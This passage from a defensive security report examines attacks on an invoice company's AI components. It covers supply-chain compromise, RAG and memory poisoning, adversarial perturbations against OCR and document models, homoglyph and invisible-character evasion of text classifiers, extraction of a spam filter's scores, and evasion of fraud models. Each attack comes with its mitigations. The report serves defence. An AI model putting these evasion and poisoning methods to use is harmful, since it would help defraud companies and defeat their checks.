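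npm's provenance reaches Build Level 2 of SLSA, a standard for software supply chains, although several reports said that the packages met Level 3 (SLSA, 2026). Level 2 requires a hosted build service and an authenticated record of the build. Level 3 also requires isolation, so that one build cannot alter another's cache and no build step can get at the signing credentials. The attack depended on doing both, and the SLSA project concludes that a Level 3 service would have stopped it. The project is judging its own standard, but its conclusion follows from how the attack worked. Level 3 would not help if the malicious code were already in the approved source.

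Both release jobs failed their tests, so the official publishing step never ran, yet new packages appeared on npm while the jobs were running. An alert for that combination could have exposed the attack within minutes, but TanStack had none. Outside researchers noticed the packages after about 20 minutes. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) also reports TanStack's admission that the attack could have gone unnoticed for far longer if the malware had not accidentally broken the tests.

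Provenance checks would have been more useful against the malicious Python client. GitLab's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* (2026) records that Mistral's repository contained no commit, version tag or release run for 2.4.6, because the upload had bypassed the normal pipeline. A customer who required a matching release record would have had grounds to reject that version. Provenance checks can catch an attacker who publishes from outside the pipeline, but not one who has taken it over.

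Independent rebuilding covers some of that gap. Another party builds the package from the same source on its own machines, where the poisoned cache does not exist, and compares the results. This works only if the same source reliably produces the same package, and it also fails to detect malicious source code. It is simpler to wait a few days before installing any new version. Researchers or registries caught the May packages within hours, so a three-day delay would have kept them out. However, the company would also get urgent security fixes three days late unless it made exceptions.

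GitHub closed the attacker's direct route for writing to the cache on 26 June, according to trackr.live's *A Fork PR Poisoned the pnpm Cache Your Release Workflow Trusted*. But in late August, Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reported ten malicious versions of another package, again all with valid provenance. The worm was still circulating in October, when it turned up in the Tensorlake npm package, according to The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026).

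### Poisoned reference documents

The company's supplier-query model did not learn the company's payment rules in training. It looks them up in an archive of supplier policies, which covers payment terms, disputed invoices and changes of bank account. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A separate model converts each passage d in the archive, and each question q, into a list of numbers, e(d) and e(q). The system scores every passage by its similarity to the question, for instance

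s(q, d) = e(q) · e(d)

and pastes the k highest-scoring passages into the language model's input. Anyone who can add a passage to the archive can therefore change the model's answers without touching its parameters.

Zou, Geng and colleagues demonstrated this in *PoisonedRAG* (2024). A poisoned passage has to rank among the top k results for the chosen question and then lead the model to the attacker's answer. The researchers built each passage from two pieces of text, one for each task. An attacker who cannot see inside the retrieval system can use the question itself as the first piece, since few texts resemble a question more closely. Five poisoned passages per question produced the attacker's answer about 90% of the time, even in collections with millions of texts.

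The size of the collection matters little because poisoned passages only have to outscore the best genuine matches. Suppose the invoice company's archive has 4,000 passages, the model reads the top five, and the genuine rule on bank changes scores 0.82. Five poisoned passages that score 0.90 would keep the rule from reaching the model. Adding another 100,000 passages about office rents would not change the result. If the model read ten passages, it would get the genuine rule, but also the five that contradict it.

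An attacker may need to plant only one passage per question, the limit Zhang and colleagues set in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025). In one of their methods, the passage describes the correct answer as outdated and presents the false one as the latest information. This is a particular danger for a policy archive, where new versions do replace old ones.

Suppose suppliers can upload their own terms of business, and the company stores them in the same archive as its policies. A dishonest supplier's document might say that requests to change a bank account now go to a new e-mail address. When another supplier asks how to change its account, the model may pass on the attacker's address. The supplier then sends its details to the attacker, who can use them in a convincing request to the real accounts team. A filter that looks for commands could easily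 miss the document, because it contains a false statement rather than hidden instructions to the model.

Majority voting protects less well against poisoned passages when few other passages answer the question. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024), by Xiang, Wu and colleagues, has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers, which limits the influence of a few bad passages. This helps with facts that many web pages repeat, but a company policy may appear in only one passage. If the system retrieves that passage, one poisoned passage and three that don't address the question, the vote is tied.

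Restricting who can write to the archive is likely to help more. The company could keep its own policies in a collection that only the accounts manager can change, and let the model use a supplier's documents only when that supplier is asking. For requests to change bank details, the company could send a fixed, approved answer instead of using the model. If a false document gets in, deleting it and any copies corrects the next lookup without retraining the model.

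Some assistants also write their own reference material by saving notes from one conversation for use in later ones. In a 2025 study of memory injection, Dong and colleagues showed that if users share an agent's memory, an attacker can plant harmful records in it just by talking to the agent as an ordinary user. Companies have tried a milder version for marketing. In February 2026 Microsoft's security researchers reported more than 50 prompts from 31 companies, many behind "summarise with AI" buttons, that told assistants to remember a company as a trusted source. Microsoft counted these attempts whether or not they changed the assistants' recommendations.

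If the supplier-query model kept such notes, one supplier's false statement about bank changes could affect its answers to everyone else. Separate memories for each supplier would confine the damage. The company would also need to record which conversation produced each note, because deleting the original e-mail would not delete the note.

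## How do small changes to an image or scan mislead a vision component?

An attacker who cannot tamper with the training data, the model or the archive can still send an adversarial input. The attacker changes the pixels of a scanned invoice so slightly that a clerk still reads it the same way, but the vision component extracts a different amount or bank account.

### A bounded change to the input

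Let x be the clean scan, stored as a list of pixel values between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Let y be the correct reading and L the measure of error from training. The attacker looks for a change δ that solves

max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

This is the reverse of training, because the attacker keeps θ fixed and adjusts the input to make the error large.

The bound ε is a rough proxy for whether a person would notice the change. Researchers most often apply it to the largest change in any pixel. Scans usually have 256 grey levels, so ε = 8/255 lets each pixel change by up to eight levels. Other bounds limit the length of δ or the number of pixels that change. Words and account records don't allow such tiny changes, so attacks on text classifiers and fraud models need other methods.

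The formula describes an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the model produces any wrong reading. A thief usually needs one particular wrong reading t, such as his own account number, so he chooses δ to minimise L(f_θ(x + δ), t) instead. This is called a targeted attack and is generally harder.

### Why many tiny changes add up

Suppose a linear model computes a score Σ wᵢxᵢ from an image of 10,000 pixels, and the weights wᵢ have an average absolute value of 0.01. The gradient of the score with respect to pixel i is wᵢ, which shows how much the score rises as that pixel gets brighter. The attacker brightens every pixel with a positive weight by 2/255 and darkens every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. All the effects then point the same way, and the score moves by

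ε · Σ|wᵢ| = (2/255) × 10,000 × 0.01 ≈ 0.78

If the model converts its score into a probability with the usual logistic function, this multiplies the odds by about 2.2 and raises a probability of 40% to 59%. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out. If the weights were equal in size, the noise would typically move the score by only 0.008, a hundredth as much. A model can therefore cope well with dust and scanner noise but still fail against a deliberate change. On a page of pure black and white, the attacker would lose about half the effect because white pixels can't be made lighter or black pixels darker.

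A neural network is not linear, but over a small enough change it behaves almost as if it were. The fast gradient sign method uses this to compute an adversarial input in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each one, and reduces the total change whenever it exceeds the bound. It is slower but usually produces a stronger attack.

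### Full knowledge, queries and transfer

Both methods require access to the model's parameters. If the company's vision component is a free model from a public site, the attacker can download it too. Otherwise, the attacker has to query the model or develop the attack on a different one.

In a query attack, the attacker sends the model slightly different images and estimates the gradient from its answers. This is easiest if the model returns a confidence score, but some methods need only the final label. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent attacks on classifiers typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries.

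A document reader may return only text, which gives the attacker less to work with. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*, tried this on DeepSeek-OCR, an openly available model for optical character recognition (OCR), the conversion of images of text into text. They scored each output by its similarity to the original reading. To estimate the gradient, they added a random pattern u to the image, subtracted the same pattern from it, and compared the two scores ℓ:

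ĝ = average over the patterns u of [ℓ(x + hu) − ℓ(x − hu)] / (2h) · u

where h sets the size of the trial change. Every pattern changes all the pixels at once, so the number of queries does not grow with the size of the page. With four patterns per step and 20 steps, the attack needed at most 181 queries per page.

The attack did not work well. With a bound of 8/255, none of the nine pages in the formal test met the threshold for success, which was a reading at most 5% similar to the original. The available runs that tried to produce a chosen text did not change the output. On a demonstration page outside the formal test, the model began repeating itself and returned 27,411 characters instead of 7,775, which would delay an invoice but not divert the payment. This small, unfinished pilot does not show whether a stronger query attack would succeed.

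The invoice company reveals even less to an attacker than DeepSeek-OCR did. A supplier learns only whether and when the company paid him, and 181 trial invoices would probably attract attention. But if the company rents a commercial document reader, the attacker can open his own account with the same vendor and practise there.

A transfer attack requires no queries to the target. The attacker computes the change on a substitute model and hopes that it also fools the target. This can work because different models often learn similar boundaries between classes. Vassilev and colleagues cite evidence that success depends on how vulnerable the target is and how complex the substitute is. Document readers prepare images in different ways, which makes transfer between them harder.

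### From Tesseract to document models

In *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images*, Song and Shmatikov (2018) attacked Tesseract, a widely used open-source OCR program, with full knowledge of its model. They chose 120 pairs of words with similar spellings and opposite meanings, such as "ascend" and "descend", and rendered them in 16 fonts. For most fonts, Tesseract read over 90% of the altered words as their opposites. The lowest rate was 79%, for plain Courier.

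The attack also worked on whole documents. In one e-mail, Tesseract read "Tuesday, May 19" as "Thursday, May 21" and five minutes as 50. On an invoice, the same method could change a due date or an amount. However, Tesseract recognises a line at a time, and its reading of a word depends on the words around it, so the attacker must compute a new change for each document and cannot reuse a doctored word from an old one.

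Song and Shmatikov also showed that their changes could mislead the next component. They took 250 newsgroup posts that they knew would fool a topic classifier if certain words changed, and altered images of the posts so that the extracted text contained those changes. The classifier assigned 86% of the resulting texts to the topic they had chosen. In the invoice system, the equivalent would be a false account code.

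Altered pixels show up as grey specks on white paper, so *FAWA* (Chen, Sun and Xu, 2020) hides them inside a watermark. A clerk is unlikely to be surprised by a pale "COPY" across an invoice. The method finds the part of the page that matters for the target word, places a watermark over it, and changes pixels only inside the mark. Against the OCR program Calamari it succeeded in every case, with 60% less perturbation and 78% fewer computing steps than earlier methods. The tests were run with full knowledge of the model and on clean, computer-rendered text.

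Newer document models skip the separate OCR step and answer questions directly from the image. In *Counterfeit Answers*, Pintore, Pintor and colleagues (2025) tested two of these models, Pix2Struct and Donut, on 1,000 real invoice-related documents with five questions each. They knew the models' parameters and the exact questions. In one attack they changed the whole page slightly. In the other they made changes of up to 96 grey levels, but only within a square in the bottom right corner whose sides were 15% of the length of the page's shorter side. The table shows how often a model answered one question exactly as they wanted.

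| Model | Limit for whole-page change | Success, whole page | Success, corner patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pix2Struct | 8 grey levels | Nearly 100% | Almost 100% |
| Donut | 32 grey levels | Just under 80% | Below 20% |

The model's other answers on the same document mostly stayed the same, which would help an attacker who wants to change only the account number. Forcing two answers at once was much harder, and success against Donut fell almost to zero. The forced answers were stock phrases such as "No Answer". Pintore and colleagues expect the method to work for invented amounts too, but they did not report testing this. Even without an attack, the two models' answers averaged only 51% and 41% similarity to the correct ones, so a company would be unwise to let either model release payments.

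Many document systems still run OCR first and pass the words, their positions and the image to a second model. Nguyen Tien and Le (2025), in *Robustness Evaluation of OCR-based Visual Document Understanding under Multi-Modal Adversarial Attacks*, attacked all three kinds of input across six families of models and four data sets. Attacks on whole lines, and attacks that combined altered positions, pixels and text, did the most damage. These results probably overstate what an outside supplier could do, because someone who only e-mails a scan cannot set the word positions directly and would have to make the OCR program produce them.

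The evidence on general-purpose multimodal models, which take in both images and text, is harder to apply to invoices. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) lists many success rates above 90%, but the attacks differ in kind and goal, and some of the attackers had full knowledge of the model. The attack in *Adversarial Confusion Attack* (2025) makes a model's next word as unpredictable as possible, which leads to incoherent or invented output. One altered image disrupted every model in a group whose parameters the researchers had. For proprietary models, the researchers removed the limit on how visible the change could be, so those examples are weak evidence about a doctored invoice that has to get past a clerk.

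*ArmorOCR* (2026) studies a related problem, text that people can read but models struggle to find or recognise. It introduces a test of 383 such images and a training method that improves results on them. An image can also mislead a multimodal model by containing written instructions. This is a form of prompt injection and doesn't require tiny pixel changes.

### Printing, scanning and compression

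Each processing step between the attacker's computer and the model can damage the perturbation. Saving the image rounds every pixel to a whole grey level, JPEG compression discards fine detail, and resizing blends neighbouring pixels. Sun and colleagues note that these losses can also remove the tiny differences that a query attack needs for its estimates.

Binarising, which turns every pixel black or white, removes more of the perturbation. If the cut-off is level 128, a white pixel that the attacker has darkened from 255 to 247 becomes white again. Song and Shmatikov's images failed on OCRopus, another OCR program, which binarises its input and so removed almost all of the perturbation.

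But an attacker can design changes specifically for black-and-white images. *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems* (Balkanski, Chase and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that flips individual pixels between black and white only at the edges of letters, where a flip looks like ordinary roughness in the print. In many cases, flipping a single pixel made Tesseract read a word as a different English word.

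Printing and scanning add blur, uneven light and slight shifts in position. An attacker can prepare for this by averaging the error over many random distortions T while he computes the change:

min over δ of E_T[L(f_θ(T(x + δ)), t)]

Song and Shmatikov used a version of this with different scalings. When they printed a perturbed image of the word "superiority" on A4 paper and scanned it, Tesseract read it as "inferiority". The perturbation was about five times larger than in their digital examples, and visibly noisy. Tesseract also rejects images that are too noisy, and it rejected more as the perturbation grew, so this success doesn't show that the attack usually survives printing.

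The invoice company receives its scans by e-mail, so the attacker never has to print anything. Pintore and colleagues rounded the pixels after every step of their attack and copied each model's resizing, then saved the forged documents as files and tested them on unmodified models. The company could compress every incoming image again, which might break a carelessly made forgery, but an attacker who expected the compression could account for it when making the forgery.

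### The tax-system fraud

MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes a case in which two people in China got past the face recognition of a local government's tax system. According to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, they created a shell company and used the system to send invoices to supposed clients. They began in 2018 and collected $77 million.

According to a copy of the ATLAS record *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System*, fraudsters used a virtual camera app to send the service a generated video in place of the camera feed. This is a simpler attack than computing a small perturbation of a genuine image, although MITRE (2023) calls it "an adversarial attack" in its fact sheet and AVID files it under "Adversarial Example".

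The case counts as evasion in the looser sense that Vassilev and colleagues use, which covers masks, wigs and deepfakes. They mention more than 80,000 attempts to fool the identity service ID.me in the second half of 2020. This kind of evasion needs a different defence, because a model trained to resist small pixel changes would still accept a convincing fake video. The service needs to check that the video comes from a real camera. *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (Mitchell, 2025) describes a newer ATLAS case in which a biometric firm's own testers passed an identity check with face-swap software and a virtual camera.

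Criminals seem to prefer simple methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them. The attackers had made these by cropping, masking or blurring images instead of computing gradients.

An invoice fraudster can similarly print his own account number on a forged invoice in plain type, and the vision component will read it correctly. A perturbation is worth the effort only if a person also looks at the page and must see something different from what the model extracts. Usually, nobody at the company looks at invoices for payments under 5,000 euros.

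### Adversarial training and randomised smoothing

In *adversarial training*, the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it the correct answers for the altered inputs:

min over θ of Σ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y)

Adversarial training takes roughly 20 times as long as ordinary training if each attack takes 20 gradient steps. It also tends to make the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018), Madry and colleagues tested it on small photographs in ten classes, with a bound of 8/255. Accuracy under a PGD attack rose from 3.5% to 45.8%, but accuracy on clean photographs fell from 95.2% to 87.3%. These figures do not carry over directly to invoices, but even a loss of one percentage point would mean 100 more misread invoices a month for the company.

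Song and Shmatikov give two reasons why the method suits OCR less well than photographs. A photo classifier chooses from a limited list of answers, while an OCR program can output any string of characters, so the developer cannot easily cover all the likely attacks. A small change to the image can also change the correct answer, as when "hire" becomes "fire".

*Randomised smoothing* runs the model on many copies of the input, each with different random noise, and returns the most common answer. For a classifier, this comes with a guarantee. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the top answer has probability p, no change shorter than

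R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can overturn it, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 98%, R is about 0.51. Length here is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen et al., 2019) tested this on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. An ordinary network of the type used gets about 76% of the pictures right. With σ = 0.25, accuracy was 67%, and for 49% of the pictures the answer was both correct and guaranteed against changes up to length 0.5. That radius is too small to cover the change of 2/255 per pixel in the linear example, which has a length of 0.78. The noise, at about 64 grey levels, would probably also make small print on an invoice unreadable.

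Vassilev and colleagues count both methods among the few defences that have held up. Researchers have broken many others, including ten methods for detecting adversarial inputs and 13 more defences. *PP3D* (2025) describes a detector of manipulative web pages that uses both the image and its OCR text. Under the strongest combined attack, it found only 4% of these pages before its developers retrained it on adversarial examples.

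### Matching the invoice to the order

Accounts departments have long compared invoices with the purchase order and the record of what arrived before paying. This check does not depend on how well a model resists pixel changes. If a perturbation makes the vision component read 4,900 euros on an invoice for 490, the purchase order in the company's database still shows 490 euros, and the software can hold the payment. The same comparison catches ordinary forgeries and accidental misreadings.

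The check works only if the attacker cannot alter the other records. The bank cheque software that Balkanski and colleagues attacked also has a cross-check. One model reads the amount in digits, another reads it in words, and the software flags the cheque if they disagree. The researchers still fooled it by changing both readings to the same wrong amount, which they could do because both amounts were on the same image. Using two different OCR programs on one invoice would have the same weakness, although an attacker would have to work harder to fool both in the same way.

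For the same reason, the company should rely on its own warehouse's record of a delivery rather than a scanned delivery note from the supplier. It also has to compare the bank account with the one in its supplier records, because a purchase order may not include an account number. A false account would then fail the check even if every amount matched.

Matching invoices to orders creates extra work and leaves gaps. If the vision component misreads 2% of invoices, clerks will have to check about 200 legitimate ones a month. Companies often allow small differences to avoid this work, but a 2% tolerance would let an attacker add 98 euros to a 4,900-euro invoice. Electricity bills, legal fees and other invoices without an order can't be matched this way, so the company would need to compare them with a contract or send them to a clerk.

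## How do altered words and records mislead text classifiers and fraud models?

After the vision component reads an invoice, the text classifier and the fraud model work with words and fields instead of pixels. An attacker can't change a word by 1%, as he could a pixel's brightness, so he has to replace or misspell it. The new text must still describe something the company might have bought.

Records must also follow accounting rules. Suppose an invoice has a net amount of 4,000 euros, 19% VAT of 760 euros and a total of 4,760 euros. An attacker who lowers the net amount to 3,950 euros must also lower the VAT to 750.50 euros and the total to 4,700.50 euros, or the figures no longer add up. An IBAN, the international form of a bank account number, has two check digits, so changing any single digit makes the number invalid.

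### Swapping words

Suppose the company sends all consultancy invoices to a manager because there is no delivery to check them against, and a supplier wants to avoid this step. A simple classifier identifies these invoices by adding up one weight per word and converting the total into a probability. For the line "Strategic consulting, March", it starts at −1.5, adds 0.8 for "strategic" and 2.1 for "consulting", and adds nothing for "March". The total of 1.4 corresponds to an 80% probability of consultancy. If the supplier replaces "consulting" with "support", which has a weight of 0.4, the total falls to −0.3 and the probability to 43%.

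If each word in a ten-word text can be kept or replaced with one of five synonyms, there are 6¹⁰ possible versions, or about 60 million, which is too many to try. An attack program can instead delete each word in turn to see how much it affects the score. It then tries replacements for the most influential word first, followed by the next most influential, until the label changes. For the ten-word text, this takes at most 60 queries. The method may miss the best combination in a neural network, where the effect of one word depends on the others.

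### Look-alike and invisible characters

Computers store each character of text as a number, and Unicode is the standard list of these numbers. The Latin "o" and the Cyrillic letter that looks just like it have different numbers. If the supplier puts the Cyrillic letter into "consulting", a clerk sees the same word, but the toy classifier has no weight for the altered word. The total falls to −0.7 and the probability of consultancy to 33%, which is lower than with the synonym.

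Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, tested four changes of this kind, none of which a reader is likely to notice:

- look-alike characters, also called homoglyphs
- invisible characters, such as a space with no width
- control characters that make the screen show text in a different order from the stored one
- a superfluous letter followed by a backspace, which removes the letter from the screen but not from the stored text

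Reordering is a particular problem for payments. In one example, the screen showed a request to send money to account 1234, but the stored digits were 4321, and a translation model produced a French sentence with account 4321.

The researchers attacked eight models from Google, Facebook, Microsoft, IBM and Hugging Face. The models' tasks were translating text, detecting toxic comments, recognising names, judging sentiment and comparing the meaning of sentences. The researchers could see only the models' outputs. For each text, a search program started with 32 random sets of changes and improved them over at most ten rounds. Every model was vulnerable to at least three of the four kinds of change.

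In the sentence-comparison task, five changes produced the label the attacker wanted in up to 80.0% of cases, compared with about 33% with no changes. The rate was still 79.6% when the attacker saw only the label, so hiding the model's confidence scores would hardly have helped. Attacks on name recognition succeeded up to 90.2% of the time, but this figure overstates their effect because a single wrongly labelled piece of text counted as a success. Invisible characters had no effect on the name and sentiment models or on IBM's toxicity classifier, probably because the software that splits text into pieces discarded them.

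These models are at least five years old, so the rates are weak evidence about a classifier the company might install today. The company can measure the rate for its own classifier with TextAttack, a free library for testing language software, which includes the attack.

Hidden characters also affect software that contains no model. When Boucher and colleagues added 250 invisible characters to a Google search for "The meaning of life", the number of results fell from about 990 million to none. In the invoice system, a duplicate check that compares invoice numbers character by character would treat a number containing an invisible character as new, and the company might pay the same bill twice.

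Criminals were using this trick before researchers studied it systematically. *Fall of Giants* (2021) describes a phishing method from late 2018 in which attackers put zero-width characters into malicious web addresses and got past Microsoft's protection for Office 365. Not every change survives being sent, however. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) sent altered text messages between real phones. Look-alike and invisible characters arrived intact on both Android and iPhone, but the sending app corrupted the reordering characters. E-mail and PDF files would need separate tests.

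### What text normalisation repairs

Normalisation rewrites text in a standard form before a model processes it. In most business text, deleting invisible characters is enough to undo an attack that inserts them, though some languages need a few of these characters for correct spelling. Normalisation can also apply backspaces and control characters so that the stored text matches what a reader sees.

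Look-alike letters are harder to clean up. The usual Unicode normalisation merges different encodings of the same character, such as "é" stored whole or as "e" plus an accent, but it leaves Cyrillic letters alone because they are different letters. The company would also need a table of look-alikes, which it could base on one published by the Unicode Consortium. Applying that table to all text would corrupt names correctly written in Cyrillic, such as a Bulgarian supplier's. A rule that flags any word with letters from two alphabets would cause less damage. Restoring the Latin letter brings the toy classifier's score for "consulting" back to 80%. The version with "support" stays at 43%, because the supplier used a different word and clean-up cannot recover the original.

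A more thorough method is to turn the text into an image and read it with OCR, which ignores everything that isn't visible. In Boucher's translation test, this stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reordering or deletions, and most of those that used look-alike characters. It also lowered the translation score on unaltered text by 6.2%, because OCR makes mistakes.

The invoice company already does this to scans. But a PDF often carries its text in digital form, and if the vision component copies that text instead of reading the page image, it copies any hidden characters too. Suppliers' e-mails never pass through OCR. *Invisible Threats*, a 2023 paper on backdoors, describes an OCR program that an attacker has trained to insert invisible characters whenever a page contains a chosen trigger. The company should therefore clean the text immediately before it reaches the classifier,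 after any OCR.

Adversarial training helps mainly against the kinds of change it includes. Salman and colleagues trained spam detectors on some attacks and tested them on others. The detectors worked against new attacks of a similar kind, but much less well against look-alike characters. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) had already found that such characters substantially reduced models' performance but barely affected human readers. One remedy it tested was to represent characters by their appearance.

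Salman and colleagues got better results by combining detectors that split text in different ways and treating a message as suspicious if any one of them flagged it. This also causes more false alarms. If three classifiers each wrongly flag 1% of the company's 10,000 invoices, clerks could have up to 300 extra invoices a month to check.

In tests without any attack, the best of three phone apps missed 8% of ordinary spam, and one online service, designed for general text, missed 85%. Spammers could get most messages past that service without swapping in Cyrillic letters.

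### Copying the Proofpoint filter

The supplier in the toy example knew the classifier's weights, but a real attacker has to discover them. The MITRE ATLAS catalogue treats avoiding AI-based security software as a separate tactic, and one of its case studies concerns Proofpoint's e-mail filter. The filter wrote its scores into the headers, the technical lines that accompany an e-mail. According to NVD's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, anyone who collected these scores could build a copy of the model.

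The researchers presented this discovery at the DerbyCon security conference in 2019. They collected scores for many e-mails and trained their own model to predict them. They could then search this copy for influential words without sending anything to Proofpoint. PromptRiskDB, a website that reproduces ATLAS records, lists "calculation", "asset" and "tyson" among the words that scored well, and "software", "99" and "unsub" among those that scored badly. The researchers used what they learned to write malicious e-mails that got good scores from the real filter.

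Numerical scores make copying much easier than plain verdicts do. Take the simplest possible filter, with the score

s(x) = b + Σ wⱼxⱼ

where xⱼ is 1 if word j occurs in the e-mail and 0 if not. Each e-mail gives the attacker one equation, so for a vocabulary of 5,000 words he can calculate b and all the weights from 5,001 suitably chosen e-mails. A filter that answers only "spam" or "not spam" reveals at most one bit each time, and the attacker needs many more e-mails to reach the same precision. Proofpoint's filter was more complicated, since AVID notes that several variables went into the score of each word, which is why the researchers trained an approximate copy instead of solving for an exact one.

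An e-mail with a good score was not necessarily delivered. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) explains that customers commonly use the engine together with another scoring service. *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, rates the flaw as low, at 3.7 out of 10. According to the ATLAS record, the e-mails bypassed the real system, but the record and Proofpoint's response may describe different installations. In another ATLAS case on PromptRiskDB, phishing pages evaded a model designed to detect imitations of well-known brands, but other parts of the same detection system caught them.

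The invoice company should keep fraud scores out of anything a supplier can see, including automatic replies. If the company pays unreviewed invoices the next morning and reviewed ones after three days, a supplier can also tell from the payment date which side of the threshold his invoice fell on. Paying every approved invoice on its due date removes that clue.

### Attacks on fraud models

Many fraud models consist of decision trees, which apply a series of tests, such as whether the amount is above 3,000 euros. A small change to the amount has no effect unless it crosses one of these limits, so the attacker has no useful gradient to follow and has to try different records and watch the score.

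Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, adapted three attacks from image recognition to such a model. Their published results use 1,000 German loan applications, with the 300 rejected ones standing in for frauds. At first the attacks failed every time because the software stopped as soon as the estimated probability of fraud fell below 50%, while the model flagged everything above 19.2%. With the right threshold, all three attacks succeeded on every application they tried.

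Many of the altered applications were impossible, though. One attack produced illegal values 87% of the time, such as a yes-or-no field containing some other value. The success rate stayed at 100% even after the researchers forced every value into a legal form and locked four fields, including age and credit history, that they assumed an applicant couldn't change.

They also tried to keep the changes away from fields that people check. Their measure of how far an altered record is from the original gives each field the weight

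α·h + β·[(1 − h)(1 − v) + h·v]

where h is 1 if people usually check the field and 0 if they don't, v is the field's importance to the model between 0 and 1, and α and β are constants. If both constants are 0.5, an important field with v = 0.9 has a weight of 0.95 when people check it and only 0.05 when they don't. The attack therefore looks for influential fields that nobody reads. In one of the three attacks, this cut the number of changes to checked fields from 592 to 214.

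One rejected application passed after the attack changed only the status of the applicant's current account. A bank could check that status if it held the account. The 100% success rate therefore depends heavily on which fields the researchers allowed the attack to change.

The attacks were much less successful against a live system. Cartella and colleagues submitted 44 altered transactions to a real fraud detector, whose owner and purpose they kept confidential. The detector gave 35 of them a lower risk score than the originals, but accepted only six (13.6%) without human review. With so few attempts, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 27%. The researchers also assumed that the attacker has the training data, which most suppliers could not get.

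Later work pays more attention to what an attacker can alter. *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (2023) covers the difference between the fields an attacker fills in and the values a model calculates from them. For example, a supplier can choose an amount, but the model may use the ratio of that amount to the supplier's average over the past year. The survey *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) lists research that takes the attacker's costs and gains into account. Results from live fraud systems remain hard to find, and companies have good reasons not to publish them.

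### Generated journal entries

Auditors use software to search a company's journal entries, the individual postings in its accounts, for signs of fraud. Schreyer, Reimer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Learning of Deepfakes in Accounting*, asked whether an insider could hide a suspicious posting among artificial ones. They trained a neural network on 307,457 lines from one year of a real company's accounts. The network compressed each posting into two numbers and learned to reconstruct it from them. Similar postings had similar numbers and formed groups that corresponded to processes such as supplier invoices or automatic payments. An insider can choose a pair of numbers within a group and use the network to generate a new posting that looks typical of that process.

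In the first example, a posting of $47,632.45 exceeds an approval limit of $25,000. The network replaces it with five postings that add up to exactly the same amount, the largest of which is $19,052.98. These would pass a rule that checks each posting separately. An insider could split the posting the same way with a calculator, and an auditor could catch either split by adding up the postings for each supplier.

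The second example hides a payment of $8,920 that stands out because it went to an account hardly anyone uses. The network generates 15 more postings to that account so that it no longer looks unusual. The postings printed in the paper range from about $7,400 to $9,100. If the rest are similar, the insider must invent more than $100,000 of payments to hide the original one, and none of the invented payments will appear on the bank statement.

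Schreyer and colleagues call their results initial evidence and did not report how often real audit software would miss the entries. The attack also requires permission to post entries in the accounting system, which the company's bot has but a supplier doesn't.

### Which invoice fields a supplier controls

A supplier who wants to get a forged invoice past the fraud model has to choose from R, the set of invoices he could really submit:

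max over x′ in R of [gain(x′) − cost(x′)], subject to s(x′) < τ

Here s is the fraud score and τ is the threshold above which a clerk sees the invoice. The previous section's bound on pixel changes doesn't apply, because the supplier doesn't mind how different the invoice looks as long as he gets paid.

| Field | Supplier's control | What limits a change |
|---|---|---|
| Wording, invoice number, day of sending | Free | The text must describe a plausible purchase |
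| Amount | Costly | A lower amount means a smaller theft, and it must match any order |
| Bank account | Costly | He needs access to the account, and it must match the supplier record |
| Payment history | Costly | It takes months of real deliveries |
| Purchase order, delivery record, earlier decisions by clerks | None | The company's own staff create them |

Suppose the fraud model adds up points like the toy classifier, starting at −3, and sends any invoice with a fraud probability above 50% to a clerk. A forged invoice for exactly 4,900 euros gets 2.5 points for a bank account added to the supplier record less than 90 days ago, 2.0 for having no purchase order, 1.2 for an amount just under the 5,000-euro limit, 0.4 for arriving on a Sunday and 0.3 for the round amount. The total is 3.4, which gives a 97% probability of fraud.

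The fake supplier can lower the model's fraud probability to 94% at no cost by sending the invoice on a Tuesday and asking for 4,912.37 euros. Asking for 4,012.37 euros instead lowers it to 82% but costs him 900 euros. To get it below 50%, he has to wait until the bank account is 90 days old, which would lower it to 27%. During those three months, somebody may call the real supplier to confirm the new account.

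Knowing all the model's weights would not help the attacker get through any sooner, because the two largest amounts, 2.5 and 2.0 points, depend on records he doesn't write. With an image model, full knowledge would let him adjust thousands of pixels. If the fraud model gave most of its weight to wording and dates, he could get through in an afternoon. The company may therefore do better with a model that is slightly less accurate on old invoices but relies more on the company's own records.

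This protection depends on how well the company controls those records. A clerk can remove 2.5 points by entering a false date for the bank account, and someone in purchasing can remove another 2.0 by creating an order after the invoice arrives.

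## How can a document give orders to a language model?

The company's supplier-query model answers e-mails, so acting on strangers' requests is part of its job. It should send a supplier a copy of his own last statement if he asks, but not a competitor's, and it has only the text it is given to tell the two requests apart.

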